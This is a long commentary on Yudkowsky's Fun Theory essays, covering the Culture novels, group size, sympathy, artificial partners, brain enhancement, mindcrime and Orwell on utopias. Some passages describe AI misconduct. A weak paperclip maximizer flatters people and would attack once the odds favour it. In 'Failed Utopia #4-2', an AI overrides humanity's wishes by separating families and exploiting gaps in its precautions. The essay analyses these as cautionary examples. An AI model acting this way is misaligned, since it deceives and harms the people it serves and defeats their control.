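Even if an AI withheld its dangerous gifts and left everyone free, people might feel superfluous beside it. Yudkowsky discusses this problem in *Amputation of Destiny* using the Culture, the setting of a series of books by the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, whom he calls "the one to beat". Norman describes the Culture in *The Culture of 'The Culture'* as Banks's vision of his "personal utopia". It has no money and almost no scarcity. Its people usually live for about four hundred years in perfect health, with glands that release pleasant drugs on request, while artificial superintelligences called Minds run the ships and cities. *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M Banks Culture Novels* (2017) finds inspiration in this picture of a socialist future.

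In *Consider Phlebas*, the first of the novels, Banks writes that the Culture can satisfy every desire from within itself except "the urge not to feel useless". It therefore sends agents to improve less advanced civilisations, and this is its only justification for its comfortable life. Yudkowsky finds this unstable, because a good life needs no outside justification and a life that does need one should change. Rescue work also ends when there is nobody left to rescue. The Minds could do the work better and faster anyway, so the human agents were given their roles to make them feel needed.

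Yudkowsky compares the Minds with Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children come to Narnia to defeat the White Witch, but Aslan gathers the army and defeats her, so the children are "just along for the ride". Laws against meddling would not solve this. He asks whether people would choose to live alongside the Minds, and become minor characters in their own history, if they could have the same health, wealth and freedom without them.

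Yudkowsky would begin with a powerful AI that has no feelings and does not meddle in people's lives. People would gradually become more intelligent and later decide for themselves whether to create Minds. An AI that created Minds straight away would be making an irreversible decision for everyone. He also allows another solution, in which there are new people whose emotions don't make them unhappy about being overshadowed.

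Chess offers some support for the idea that people would feel less overshadowed by an AI without feelings, though this isn't obvious. People still treat the human world champion as the champion, perhaps because they don't think of the stronger programs as rival people. Building AIs without feelings would do less to keep people useful, because such a machine could make doctors just as unnecessary as a Mind would, and nobody would want it left unused while patients died.

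A reader called Zubon raised another difficulty, that if people can grow into Minds, someone will do it first and overshadow everyone else. Yudkowsky suggested making time pass more slowly for those who grow fast. Suppose one person's abilities grow by 5% in each year she experiences, and her neighbour's by 1%. They would stay level if she experienced about one year for every five of his. She would then miss most of her neighbours' lives. Another reader thought such differences would split society.

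On LessWrong, conscious bob defended the Culture, arguing that Banks had put the problem into the story deliberately. The Idirans, who fight the Culture in *Consider Phlebas*, regard sentient machines as an abomination and expect the Minds to decide one day that humans are wasteful. He added that people are free to leave the Culture, and do. This means the Minds don't trap them, but it does little to help someone who wants to stay among friends and still matter.

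Another defender said that human societies keep collapsing because ambitious people seize power, and that only something like the Minds could stop them. This is a strong argument for a powerful guardian, though the guardian need not have feelings. The same reader thought that trade would keep humans useful, since a country that is worse at producing everything can still gain by trading. Someone replied with an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets a year, and a human can make one of either. Together they could make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. But if the resources that support the human could support a second Mind instead, the two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. Trade is therefore not a reason for the Minds to keep humans, so humans in the Culture depend on the Minds' goodwill.

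Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was just stating his own intuitions, which differed from most people's. Yudkowsky asked how else one could argue about terminal values than by describing a future and seeing whether people wanted it. By that standard, the replies were mixed. One reader said he would definitely want new superintelligences nearby, for the sake of diversity, and that he would never be the main character anyway.

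### Being one of billions

Most people today are in that reader's position. *Dunbar's Function* argues that the modern world is too big for human minds, even without any superintelligences in it. The title refers to the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who compared group sizes in 36 genera of primates with their neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex divided by that of the rest of the brain. He extended the trend to humans and got a group size of 148, usually rounded to 150. *Dunbar's Number* (2025) gives a 95% confidence interval of about 100 to 231.

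Yudkowsky says that taking Dunbar's number of 150 literally is "more or less bogus". Hunter-gatherer bands typically had 30 to 50 members, and player groups in *World of Warcraft* were most tightly connected at about 50. By Dunbar's own figures, a primate group of 150 would have to spend 43% of its time on grooming, which suggests that 150 is an upper limit rather than an ideal size.

Patrik Lindenfors, Andreas Wartel and Johan Lind (2021) went further, repeating the calculation with newer data and with methods that allow for species being related. One set of analyses gave average group sizes of 69 to 109, with 95% intervals as wide as 4 to 520. Another gave 16 to 42, with intervals as wide as 2 to 336. They concluded that the limit for humans cannot be worked out from primate brains. Dunbar still defends his number, and some evidence for it does not depend on brains. In three historical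 samples of small farming communities, settlements of about 50, 150 and 500 people were unusually common and lasted longer.

This dispute doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's argument. Even if the limit were 520 people, the world's population would be about 15 million times larger, so nobody could know more than a tiny fraction of the people whose decisions affect them or whom they compare themselves with.

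A calculation that is not in the essay shows how a group's size affects its members' chances of excelling. Suppose a band of 50 people values 25 skills, such as tracking, singing and settling quarrels, and talent for one is unrelated to talent for another. The chance that a given person is best at none of them is (49/50)^25, or about 60%, so about 40% of the band are best at something.

| People | Skills | Share who are best at something |
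|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 40% |
| 150 | 25 | 15% |
| 5,000 | 25 | 0.5% |
| 8 billion | 25 | 1 in 320 million |
| 8 billion | 1 million | at most 1 in 8,000 |

In real bands the share was probably lower than 40%, because some people are good at many things. Inventing new skills would help, but a world of 8 billion would need about 4 billion of them to match the band. Yudkowsky thinks most of these skills would be artificial, like being the best at playing tennis with a football. He calls a specialism natural if it would arise even without too many people competing for a place. Newton could specialise in physics as a whole, but today nobody could master the whole subject, even if they were the only physicist.

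This matters only if people care about their rank. Yudkowsky cites a survey in which Harvard students would rather earn $50,000 when others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 when others earned $200,000. But Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, who published the survey in 1998, found that about half of their respondents, who included staff as well as students, chose the lower income. Readers also pointed out that millions of people migrate to richer countries, where they often rank lower. One Canadian had seen immigrants who earned more than before but were still despondent about their lost standing. People seem to care about both rank and income, in proportions that vary a lot.

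People in large groups also lose control over the rules they live under. Members of a band could argue with their leader, and leave with their friends if that failed. An employee of a large company may not know who made a rule. Yudkowsky thinks that people argue about national politics with an intensity that made sense only when they could change the outcome. A reader answered that people discuss politics partly to understand it, as they discuss the weather, and that they can vote.

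Yudkowsky hopes that the world will eventually become a single community. If minds grew, each person could keep track of more people, and new knowledge would create more natural specialisms. A single community would be possible only if the number of people each person could keep track of grew faster than the population. If that number started at 150 and grew by 1% a year, it would reach 8 billion in about 1,800 years, provided the population stayed the same. If the population also grew by 1% a year, it would never catch up. One reader asked how people could live by their own strength while specialising ever more narrowly, and the essay doesn't resolve this.

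People who don't want to wait can join a smaller group. In a choir of fifty, for example, someone is the best alto, and a member who dislikes the conductor's rules can complain to him after rehearsal. But the members have to avoid comparing themselves with the singers they hear on recordings.

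## Other people, altered emotions and newly made minds

A choir offers its members company as well as the chance to be its best alto. When a nervous soloist misses her entry, the others wince. Yudkowsky thinks this kind of sympathy is one of the most valuable things about human beings. He had listed it first, before boredom and consciousness, among the qualities aliens would need before humans could befriend them, and in *Sympathetic Minds* he explains why.

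### Predicting a mind and caring about it

Yudkowsky uses "empathy" to mean predicting other people by using your own brain as a model. Brains are too complicated for anyone to work out their behavior from scratch, as physicists worked out gravity. But other people's brains are very similar to yours, so you can put your own into a similar state and see what happens. To predict how your brother will take losing a promotion, you imagine losing it yourself. In sympathy, the other person's state also changes yours, so you smile when he smiles and hurt when he hurts.

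Natural selection could have produced sympathy easily, because the machinery for mirroring others already existed. A mother who winces when her child winces will help with hunger, cold and bullying without needing a separate urge for each. The same tendency would have helped people keep allies. Yudkowsky suspects that the most formidable person in a tribe was usually the one who could call on the most friends, rather than the strongest or cleverest.

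Yudkowsky's account relies on mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same. Researchers have recorded them directly in monkeys, but still disagree about how much they contribute to understanding others. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) found that 12 people born unable to feel pain judged pain from other people's faces about as well as anyone else, though they tended to underrate injuries when they couldn't see the victim's reaction. Yudkowsky's claim that empathy is the only way for a human to understand another mind is therefore too strong. But the finding supports his claim about machines, since it shows that predicting a feeling doesn't require sharing it.

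An AI could completely separate predicting people from sharing their feelings. A person in a dark room can't use her visual cortex for hearing, but a computer can reassign its resources at will. An AI could therefore predict you by running a model of you alongside its own thinking, without ever sharing your mood. A paperclip maximizer too weak to get its way by force would use such a model to find out what makes people like it, and might learn to smile. To picture this attitude toward people, Yudkowsky suggests imagining yourself as a woodsaw with levers on it, some of which make the saw produce coins. He says that imagining hatred doesn't work, since hating somebody still treats them as a person.

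Readers of *Sympathetic Minds* disagreed about whether humans could make deals with a maximizer. One thought any deal it offered would be a lie, and that people should open fire instead of greeting it. Another replied that a maximizer is frightening only if it is powerful, and that a weak one would cooperate with humans to the benefit of both.

The second reader is right as long as the machine stays weak. Suppose trade with humans will bring it 1,000 paperclips a year for fifty years, a successful attack would bring it a billion, and a failed attack would destroy it. It will attack as soon as its chance of success exceeds 1 in 20,000. A human trader might make the same calculation, but most would also object to killing the people they trade with. Yudkowsky accepts that unsympathetic aliens might keep treaties out of fear of reprisal, but he denies that they could ever be our friends.

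### Partners made to order

The day after that essay, Yudkowsky published *Interpersonal Entanglement*, which discusses a suggestion from an online chat that living in a volcano lair with catgirls would probably be a vast improvement for most of humanity. Yudkowsky takes this seriously as a minimum standard, and says that anyone whose grand vision of the future is less fun than the volcano lair should just go with the lair. He objects only to the catgirls, by which he means romantic partners of either sex who have no experiences. The term doesn't cover humans who choose to grow tails.

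Yudkowsky objects that if people moved the pleasure of love to a partner with no mind, they would lose the most complex kind of fun available to them, a loss he puts in the same class as losing boredom. He argues that other people's brains are the most complicated things in anybody's life, and that romance is the most complicated way of dealing with them, since it involves being kind to someone, negotiating with them and sometimes outwitting them, while their moods affect yours. People underrate this complexity because they handle it without conscious effort, whereas calculus feels hard.

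Yudkowsky admits that love between men and women already has a problem, because evolution shaped the sexes partly against each other and neither is what the other would most like. A woman must invest at least nine months in a child, while a man may invest a few minutes and can't be as certain as she is that the child is his. Yudkowsky imagines the men retreating to the east side of the galaxy with their ideal catgirls and the women to the west with their catboys. He finds this "kind of sad" and thinks that a few small psychological changes in both sexes could remove most of the frustration instead.

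One of the mismatches he mentions is well supported. Julius Frankenbach and colleagues (2022) combined 211 studies and found that men's sex drive is stronger than women's by about 0.69 standard deviations on average. If both sexes follow bell curves of equal width, the woman has the stronger drive in about 31% of randomly chosen mixed couples. But better matchmaking can't remove the difference for everyone. If men and women paired up in order of sex drive, strongest with strongest, each man would still be 0.69 standard deviations above his partner. This is what Yudkowsky means when he says that everyone may have a soulmate somewhere until you consider the competition. His small changes look more promising, because moving each sex's average about 0.35 standard deviations toward the other's would close the gap.

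His other evidence is weaker. He guessed that same-sex couples are happier than heterosexual ones because they avoid the conflict between the sexes, and a quick web search seemed to confirm it. Lawrence Kurdek (2004) found that gay and lesbian couples did as well as or better than married heterosexual couples on most of the study's measures. However, Gunnar Andersson and colleagues (2006) found that in Norway and Sweden, registered partnerships between men ended in divorce more often than heterosexual marriages, and partnerships between women ended in divorce most often. These same-sex couples had fewer children to keep them together, so divorce is an imperfect measure of unhappiness. Still, the figures don't suggest that most of the difficulties couples face disappear when both partners are the same sex.

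### Objections to the essay

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood one sex or the other. One argued that men might accept artificial partners, but women mainly want a man who can earn money and own property, so very few would be happy with a catboy. This generalisation is cruder than Yudkowsky's, and the popularity of romance novels, whose fictional heroes have no real money or property, counts against it. The picture of a divided galaxy leaves out gay men and lesbians, who have no romantic reason to join the split. Another reader suggested making everyone bisexual and less monogamous, and someone who was already both replied that he saw no reason everyone should be.

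A better objection is that artificial partners might be more interesting than human ones. The best chess player might get better games from a computer than from any person, although the computer feels nothing. Somebody designing a partner to make a life go well, and not merely to please, could search among far more kinds of mind than evolution tried. The reader who raised this objection argued that giving up artificial partners might be an enormous sacrifice and that Yudkowsky was making it look small, but did not claim that such partners would be better.

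Yudkowsky answered that more than complexity is at stake. Someone who loves a being without feelings must either deceive themselves about it or stop caring whether their partner feels anything. They also lose the chance of closer bonds in future, such as sharing another person's feelings directly. This answers the chess example, because players don't care whether the computer enjoys the game, but most people want the person they love to be happy.

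Even so, his reply doesn't help people who have nobody. One reader suggested that involuntary celibacy might be worse than an artificial lover for someone who fails to find love. Others proposed better matchmaking or dating advice, which would help some lonely people but can't change the overall numbers. People can now form attachments to chatbots, and the early evidence on the effects is mixed. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2024) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 chatbot users for four weeks and found that the heaviest users were lonelier and spent less time with people. Since participants chose how much to use the chatbot, loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

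One reader, who used pornography within a happy relationship, sensibly pointed out that people pity someone who has only pornography but not someone who also has a partner. The same might be true of catgirls. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against replacing human partners altogether, but even in that case he concedes he can't show that his wish to keep humanity together should bind anyone who doesn't share it.

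Several readers said they would rather design a partner who suited them perfectly and was also a real person, with friends and interests of her own, than choose between a human stranger and an unfeeling machine. Yudkowsky had set this idea aside because creating people to staff a volcano lair raises "a whole 'nother class of objections". He took it up the next day, 21 January, in a short story.

### Failed Utopia #4-2

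Stephen Grass wakes on the floor of a windowless stone cell and feels too light. His old scars have faded, and a fingertip he lost years ago has grown back. The most beautiful woman he has ever seen is crying in the corner and insisting that she had nothing to do with it. When Stephen warns her that he is happily married, she tells him that he no longer is. A withered figure then appears and assures him that his wife Helen and daughter Lisa are well and will have long, happy lives, but says that he won't see them again for a long time, and that by then things between them will have changed.

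The figure explains itself with a fable. An almost wise man found a lamp with an infant genie in it. He decided to raise it himself so that it would not twist his wishes, as genies do in stories, and he wished only for people to be happy, because he thought this wish contained all the others. He taught the genie that love brings more lasting happiness than possessions do, and gave it 107 precautions, including bans on lying to people and tampering with their minds. Then the genie grew up in about three hours, much sooner than he expected. The woman says more plainly that somebody wrongly programmed a self-improving AI, which has become extremely powerful.

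The AI has decided that men and women can't make each other as happy as specially made partners could. It has therefore made Mars and Venus habitable and sent the men to Mars and the women to Venus. It has created a new kind of woman for the men, called the verthandi, and male equivalents for the women. One of the verthandi is sharing Stephen's cell.

The AI obeys its precautions throughout. It tells Stephen the truth, although the truth makes him hate the AI, and it leaves his love for Helen as it was. Another precaution requires it to die if 90% of humanity wants it dead, and during the conversation the figure is just below that and rising. The AI tells Stephen that what it has done will remain in place, and it leaves him with the woman. Stephen, at first too bewildered to be angry, is by now grieving for his family and afraid of how strongly the woman attracts him.

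The AI knows that nearly everybody hates what it has done, but its maker gave it the goal of making people happy, and it considers what they want only where one of the 107 precautions requires it to. Each precaution blocks one bad way of reaching the goal, and the AI takes the best way left. The ban on tampering with minds even rules out the small psychological changes that Yudkowsky himself prefers. The AI can't alter husbands and wives to suit each other better, so it breaks up families and creates new partners, which no precaution forbids.

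In a later discussion, *[SEQ RERUN] Failed Utopia #4-2*, one reader asked whether the verthandi were catgirls. By Yudkowsky's definition they don't seem to be, because the woman in the cell cries and fears that Stephen will blame her for something she didn't do. If she is a person, the AI has created billions of people designed to love grieving strangers. Sending everyone home to Earth wouldn't simply undo the mistake, because it would abandon the verthandi.

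### Readers who would have moved there

Many of Yudkowsky's readers said they preferred this world to the real one. About 60 million people die each year in the real world, while in the story the AI has cured disease and ageing. Helen and Lisa are alive, and Stephen may meet them again. The AI has also removed itself, so people can govern their own affairs. A later post, *My favorite depiction of utopia*, lists the story among "utopian (or utopia-adjacent)" worlds.

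Yudkowsky agreed that he would probably press a button that swapped our world for this one, because people are dying now and the swap would give humanity more time to build a better AI. He didn't think the story described a likely accident, because programmers who made mistakes of this kind would be more likely to kill everyone.

These reactions don't refute him, since he called the story a failed utopia, not a nightmare. He was comparing its world with the one the same technology could have produced, in which Stephen would have his fingertip, his long life and his family. But the reactions do show that an AI with slightly wrong values could still improve on the present, if it cared about human happiness and its precautions held.

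The story also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's advice to judge a paradise by a typical day years later. "Failed Utopia #4-2" shows only the moment of hearing the news, and the AI's death depends on a poll taken on the first day. Ten years later, Stephen might well be happier than he had ever been with Helen. Yudkowsky can reply that Stephen cared about Helen in particular as well as his own happiness, so a later Stephen who was content without her would still lack what the earlier Stephen wanted. This reply depends on the view that people can value things outside their own experience. Readers who doubt this have more reason to like the story's world.

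One reader complained that Stephen mentions no female colleagues, team-mates or board-game rivals, which gave the impression that women exist only for romance. Another answered that the story covers perhaps ten minutes in which a man learns that he has lost his wife. That excuses Stephen, but the complaint does apply to the AI's plan, which separates mothers from sons and ends friendships between men and women. A perfect lover does not replace those relationships.

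### Why enlarging a brain is likely to damage it

The AI in the story would not change human minds, but people who live for thousands of years might want to change their own. Yudkowsky wrote "Growing Up is Hard" (4 January) for people who talk about becoming a hundred times as smart as if it were like turning up a dial.

His main example is Williams syndrome, which results from the loss of a small stretch of chromosome 7. Children with it lack the usual fear of strangers. They tend to start talking late, but language usually becomes one of their strengths, while many go on struggling with shapes and arithmetic. Terrence Deacon, in *The Symbolic Species* (1997), explained part of this by the proportions of the brain. The back of the cortex is smaller than usual while the frontal areas are spared, so signals from the frontal areas, including those that direct attention to words and faces, prevail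 more often than they should. On Deacon's account, enlarging the human frontal cortex further could upset a balance between parts that evolved together, so the fact that it is already larger than a chimpanzee's doesn't show that more of it would make people cleverer.

The brain has been tested billions of times, but only within the range of conditions our ancestors met. Yudkowsky points out that a chemical imbalance too subtle for researchers to pin down can leave an ordinary student convinced that everyone around him is part of a conspiracy. Each part of the brain depends on the other parts working as they always have. One change to the brain might succeed, but each success leaves the next change further outside the tested range.

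A calculation that isn't in the essay shows how much this matters. If each of twenty changes has a 99% chance of doing no harm, whatever came before, the chance that none of them does harm is 82%. If each change's chance of doing no harm is instead one percentage point lower than the last, falling from 99% for the first to 80% for the twentieth, the overall chance is only 10%.

Healthy adults' brains differ in volume by several hundred cubic centimetres, so the design tolerates some changes in size. But evolution has already tested this variation, which mostly preserves the proportions between the parts. Nick Bostrom has suggested asking of any proposed enhancement why, if it is easy and has no drawbacks, we didn't already evolve it. Sometimes the answer is reassuring. For example, a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal, but a reader noted that Caesarean sections have relaxed that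 limit. The argument therefore gives people a reason to find out what limited a trait before changing it, but doesn't show that every change will fail.

Yudkowsky describes two ways of going further. A Friendly AI could alter one part of the brain while adjusting the twenty-five others affected by the change, slowly enough that the person remained the same person. Alternatively, people could experiment on themselves and restore an earlier backup when something went wrong. But some kinds of madness might take years to show, and someone whose goals had drifted a little at a time might not notice. He thinks trial and error has some chance of working, but that its worst outcome, insane and immensely powerful people ruling everyone else, is worse than extinction.

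### Changing sex, and changing back

In *Changing Emotions*, published the next day, Yudkowsky cites a man on a mailing list who had talked of making a female but "otherwise identical" copy of himself. Yudkowsky examines in detail what it would take for a man to become a woman in mind as well as body, and then to change back after a week.

Even just giving a man a female body would require large changes to the parts of his brain that control movement and sense the limbs. A male judo expert would have to relearn judo, or an AI would have to rewrite his skills. He would still have a man's desires, and would be wearing the body "like a suit of clothing". Swapping his Y chromosome for an X would not help, because his brain has already developed. Replacing his brain with the one he would have had if he had been born female would amount to killing him and creating someone like a twin sister.

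If he changed gradually, his brain would pass through intermediate stages that, unlike male and female brains, evolution has never tested. He would also keep memories formed by a male brain, and might look back on his old desires with incomprehension or horror. Yudkowsky's solution is to keep the old circuits alongside the new ones, so that the woman could recall the man's memories as he experienced them. This brain would be more complicated than any human brain so far, and the man would have to keep it after changing back in order to remember his week as a woman.

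A trans woman who read the essay objected that it treats gendered behaviour as fixed in the brain at birth. She thought such behaviour should be presumed social in origin unless shown otherwise. In her experience, being a woman is a way of seeing yourself and wanting others to see you. She also thought people who change sex should not have to justify themselves any more than people who change religion.

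Brain research gives each side some support. Daphna Joel and colleagues (2015) examined scans of more than 1,400 brains and found that most were mixtures and few had only features typical of one sex. Adam Chekroud and colleagues (2016) replied that a computer program could still tell male brains from female ones about 93% of the time from the whole pattern of features. Male and female brains therefore differ on average, but Yudkowsky exaggerates when he describes two separate designs, each consistent throughout. Many healthy people already fall somewhere between the two.

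The trans woman's experience also shows that people can change sex and remain themselves. Her change differed from the one Yudkowsky described, since she didn't need the brain of an imaginary twin. Other readers said that most people who wonder what it is like to be the other sex mean something much simpler, such as keeping their own mind in a different body and letting it adapt. Yudkowsky's example therefore works better as a warning about redesigning emotions than as a description of changing sex.

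Yudkowsky thinks emotions are among the most dangerous things to alter, because someone who makes the wrong change will not want to change back. He doesn't think people should keep exactly their current emotions, since he can't imagine anyone still wanting chocolate-chip cookies when the last sun goes cold. But he would start with small changes, and would rather improve people's surroundings before altering their minds, as he had also argued when discussing how people get used to good things.

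One reader answered that surroundings and emotions are parts of one system, and that humanity has already transformed its surroundings while leaving its emotions alone, with results that have not been especially good. He proposed changes that would expire automatically, like the lock modelled on Windows XP, but could last up to a century and would leave the person's memories intact. However, the restored brain might be unable to make sense of those memories.

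### Models that might be people

An AI would need to understand people's minds in great detail before it could help them alter those minds safely. In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky argues that gaining this understanding could itself be a moral disaster. Astronomers predicted the planets' movements much better once they replaced circles upon circles with moment-by-moment calculations of each planet's path. Similarly, an AI trying to predict a person as well as possible might end up simulating that person's thoughts. An accurate model of Yudkowsky would say it was conscious if asked, for much the same reasons that he does. If those reasons are what make him conscious, the model is conscious too. An AI might try out trillions of such models and delete each one that made a wrong prediction.

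The philosopher John Searle objected to this kind of reasoning on the grounds that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anybody wet. But a simulation of an adding machine does add. Whether a simulated person is a person depends on whether minds are more like storms or addition in this respect, which is still an open question.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI's makers can protect models that might be people without fully explaining consciousness. They need a test, which he calls a nonperson predicate, that returns 0 if it can certify that a model is not a person and 1 otherwise.

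| | Test returns 0 (the AI may run the model) | Test returns 1 (the AI may not) |
|---|---|---|
| The model is a person | Must never happen | Correct |
| The model is not a person | Correct | Allowed, but the AI loses a useful model |

A test that always returns 1 is perfectly safe but useless, because it would forbid even a model of a thermostat. A test that approved only models with less memory than a pocket calculator would be nearly as useless. Yudkowsky says he has no test worth using. If he had several, the AI could run any model that at least one of them approved, so each test would have to reject every model that is a person.

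Even a tiny error rate would be serious at this scale. If a test failed to recognise one person in a billion, and the AI considered a trillion models that were people, it would create and delete about a thousand people. The real number would probably be much higher, because the AI would be searching for the most accurate models that the test allowed. If the most accurate model is a person, the search will tend to find the kinds of people the test misses.

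Hanson asked why the AI couldn't solve this problem itself, since there is little point in building one if its makers must first answer every hard moral question. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have to work out what consciousness is without simulating anything conscious, and so would need the answer before it could safely start looking. Another reader pointed out that the AI could still reason about a forbidden model in general terms, as a mathematician can prove things about a program without running it. Yudkowsky accepted this. The AI could therefore still consider every hypothesis about people, though the test would limit how it did so.

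This problem is now usually called "mindcrime". *Mindcrime* notes that most worries about advanced AI concern what the machine does to the outside world, but a superintelligence might harm nobody outside and still contain trillions of people who suffer and die. One way to avoid this without a reliable test for whether a model is a person is to use an AI only for tasks that don't require detailed models of people, such as some kinds of engineering. That would rule out much of what the Fun Theory essays hope for, including help with redesigning emotions.

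Some readers doubted that such a test is possible even in principle. Being a person might be a matter of degree, as the difference between a fly, a dog and a human suggests. A cautious test could handle this by rejecting anything that might be a person to any significant extent. "Person" might also turn out to be a confused idea, and then a nonperson predicate would have nothing clear to test for. Even then, most people would think it wrong to make billions of minds that beg not to be deleted.

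### Whether the first powerful AI should be a person

The AI itself might be a person, as might the models inside it. In "Nonsentient Optimizers", which *[SEQ RERUN] Nonsentient Optimizers* summarises, Yudkowsky argues for building an AI that its makers know is not conscious, if they can. That would remove many ethical difficulties. Programmers may rewrite a tool whenever they find a mistake, but rewriting a person without consent looks like brain surgery on an unwilling patient. His simpler reason was that he wasn't ready to be a father.

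"Can't Unbirth a Child" (28 December) gives his main reason. In its example, somebody creates a sentient AI, which becomes lonely and makes trillions of others, all different. They are peaceful, support themselves and care about each other, but they also care very strongly about making giant cheesecakes, and they ask for the vote. Eight trillion of them would leave today's eight billion humans with 0.1% of the electorate. Letting them vote might turn nearly all of the galaxy into cheesecake, while refusing would make humans an aristocracy ruling over people who have done nothing wrong. Yudkowsky advises against creating trillions of people who care about cheesecake.

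Yudkowsky has the same worry, on a smaller scale, about proposals to mix human genes into chimpanzees. The resulting people might be rather dull, with allies but no real friends, and might want to stay that way forever. They would have every right to, but their makers could have given them better lives by waiting until they knew more.

A single sentient superintelligence might be enough to cause the problem. If it ran a trillion trains of thought at once, and each counted morally as much as a human being, its interests could outweigh those of everyone now alive. It would then have a moral claim to overshadow people. Yudkowsky therefore thinks the first superintelligence should be nonsentient, because people can add consciousness later but can't morally take it away.

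One reader thought the cheesecake example made the argument look stronger than it is. If the new people instead wanted to fill the universe with as many minds as it could hold, humans might still resist, but they would be less sure that they were right. Another reader replied that the real danger lies in goals that allow no compromise. People usually want things that come in degrees. Someone who loves cheesecake can be quite happy with a galaxy or two of it and leave the rest to others, but someone who thinks a universe is worthless if it contains one molecule of anything else can't share with anybody. He concluded that people should create only minds whose wishes can be partly satisfied. This rule is useful, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question about votes, since even reasonable cheesecake lovers would expect a share in proportion to their numbers.

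A reader who wanted faster change pointed out that children will die because nobody cures their diseases in time. That is a strong argument against waiting to build a helpful AI, but a weak one against making it nonsentient, because a machine without feelings could find the cures just as well. It would count against Yudkowsky only if learning to build such a machine took many extra years. He had no estimate of how long that would take and no test for whether he had succeeded.

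## Pain, stories and why imagined paradises repel

Even if people altered their own minds and created new ones wisely, they would still have to want to live in the resulting future. George Orwell explained why imagined paradises fail that test in "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun" (1943), a Christmas essay he wrote for the left-wing weekly *Tribune* under the name John Freeman.

Orwell's examples include William Morris's *News from Nowhere*, where everyone is kind and reasonable and the effect is "a sort of watery melancholy". H. G. Wells imagined a future without war, dirt, disease or overwork. Orwell wanted to abolish those things too, but he doubted that anyone wanted to live in Wells's world, and thought that some people had become fascists partly to avoid it. Jonathan Swift's failure struck him most. Swift attacked human beings brilliantly in *Gulliver's Travels*, but the creatures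 he admired were the Houyhnhnms, rational horses who never quarrel, avoid strong affection and seem rather glad to die. Orwell also noted that preachers could terrify a congregation with the details of Hell but fell back on words like "bliss" to describe Heaven.

Orwell thinks this is because people can picture happiness only by contrast. The Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol* are convincingly happy because they are poor and for once have enough to eat. Medieval songs about spring were joyful because spring brought fresh meat after months of salt pork. He compares inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache. If so, a permanent paradise can't appeal to us, because the relief would wear off.

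One of Orwell's examples suggests that contrast doesn't fully explain why some depictions of happiness work. He says that Dickens also succeeded with Christmas in *The Pickwick Papers*, but the party there takes place at a prosperous farm, among people who have plenty to eat all year. They dance, flirt and slide on a frozen pond until Mr Pickwick falls through the ice.

Orwell concludes that socialists should aim at human brotherhood instead of happiness, without trying to foresee the details. In the comments on *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky called this an applause light, a phrase that wins approval but has no definite meaning. He asked how a world of brotherhood would differ from the dreary harmony of the horses. Orwell had a reasonable defence, since people could want the Second World War to end without being able to describe a peaceful world. But that defence only helps while the evils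 to be removed are obvious, and doesn't help anyone choose between two futures without those evils.

### From a good story to a good life

Yudkowsky came to the problem partly as a writer of fiction. In *Serious Stories* he recalls that he couldn't write stories as a child because he made things go well for his characters. The novelist Orson Scott Card corrected this by saying that stories are about people's pain, and the writing teacher Jack Bickham added that every scene must end in disaster. These lessons led Yudkowsky to assume that nobody could set a story in a successful future, since he then pictured superintelligent AI as a safe genie that would let people wish their problems away.

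Later he wondered whether the lack of stories had been a warning. He sets out the argument like this:

1. A world without pain or sorrow contains no stories worth reading.
2. A world you wouldn't want to read about is a world where you wouldn't want to live.
3. So every good life must contain a little pain.

The first premise is too strong. Readers of the essay pointed to comedies such as *Lysistrata*, which has been funny for over two thousand years. Comedies still need things to go wrong, but the trouble can be slight. Yudkowsky himself suggests that a story may need only striving. A novel about two friends racing to prove the same theorem could be exciting even if the loser was delighted for the winner.

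The second premise is weaker still. Twenty years of a contented marriage might fill one sentence of a novel, because the reader can't taste the dinners or share the private jokes. Yudkowsky accepts that the best story and the best life meet different standards, and says that stories have to "shout" because a reader's brain is a long way from the printed page. One reader thought nearly every fictional world was a great place to visit, but wanted to live as "the guy sitting at his computer, doing accounting things". He enjoyed reading about people who faced big obstacles, but did not want any himself.

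So the argument fails as a proof, but it can be a useful warning. If you can't imagine a story set in some future, perhaps nobody there has anything to do, as in the world of the genie. Or perhaps the people there are content in ways that would bore a stranger. You would have to look at how they spend their days to find out which.

Yudkowsky also has a simpler explanation for why so many great stories are tragedies. As humans are built now, pain is easier to produce than pleasure. A novice can cause agony in seconds with one kick, but Yudkowsky expects that even a talented lover would need hours to produce pleasure as intense. Happiness may be too mild for a novel. If so, that is because of the human nervous system, which people might one day change, and it doesn't show that suffering makes a life better.

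### Ending all pain or only the worst

Yudkowsky considers two ways to treat pain in a good future. One is to abolish it, as the painless aliens of "Three Worlds Collide" have done. The other, which he calls "the path of courage", is to abolish only the kinds of pain that destroy people, such as torture, starvation and years of grinding misery, and to make people stronger so that the rest is less frightening. People would still have broken legs and broken hearts, but there would be "no broken people". They would still feel the pain of a burnt finger or of having hurt a friend.

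The usual practical objection to abolishing pain is that people need it. Those born unable to feel it have to check themselves constantly for cuts and burns. A reader described a girl with such a condition who was mostly blind from injuries she had done to herself. Yudkowsky guesses that an urge to avoid damage could serve the same purpose without the awful feeling.

The surgeon Paul Brand tried something similar with leprosy patients, who injure themselves because the disease has destroyed their nerves. In *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), written with Philip Yancey, he describes fitting them with sensors that gave a warning signal when they pressed too hard. Patients ignored the signals when they wanted to finish a task. His team then used electric shocks, and patients switched the device off before doing anything that would trigger a shock. Any warning system that people can overrule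 has this problem. Yudkowsky's replacement might avoid it, because a person with a strong built-in dislike of holding hot pans would not want to overrule it.

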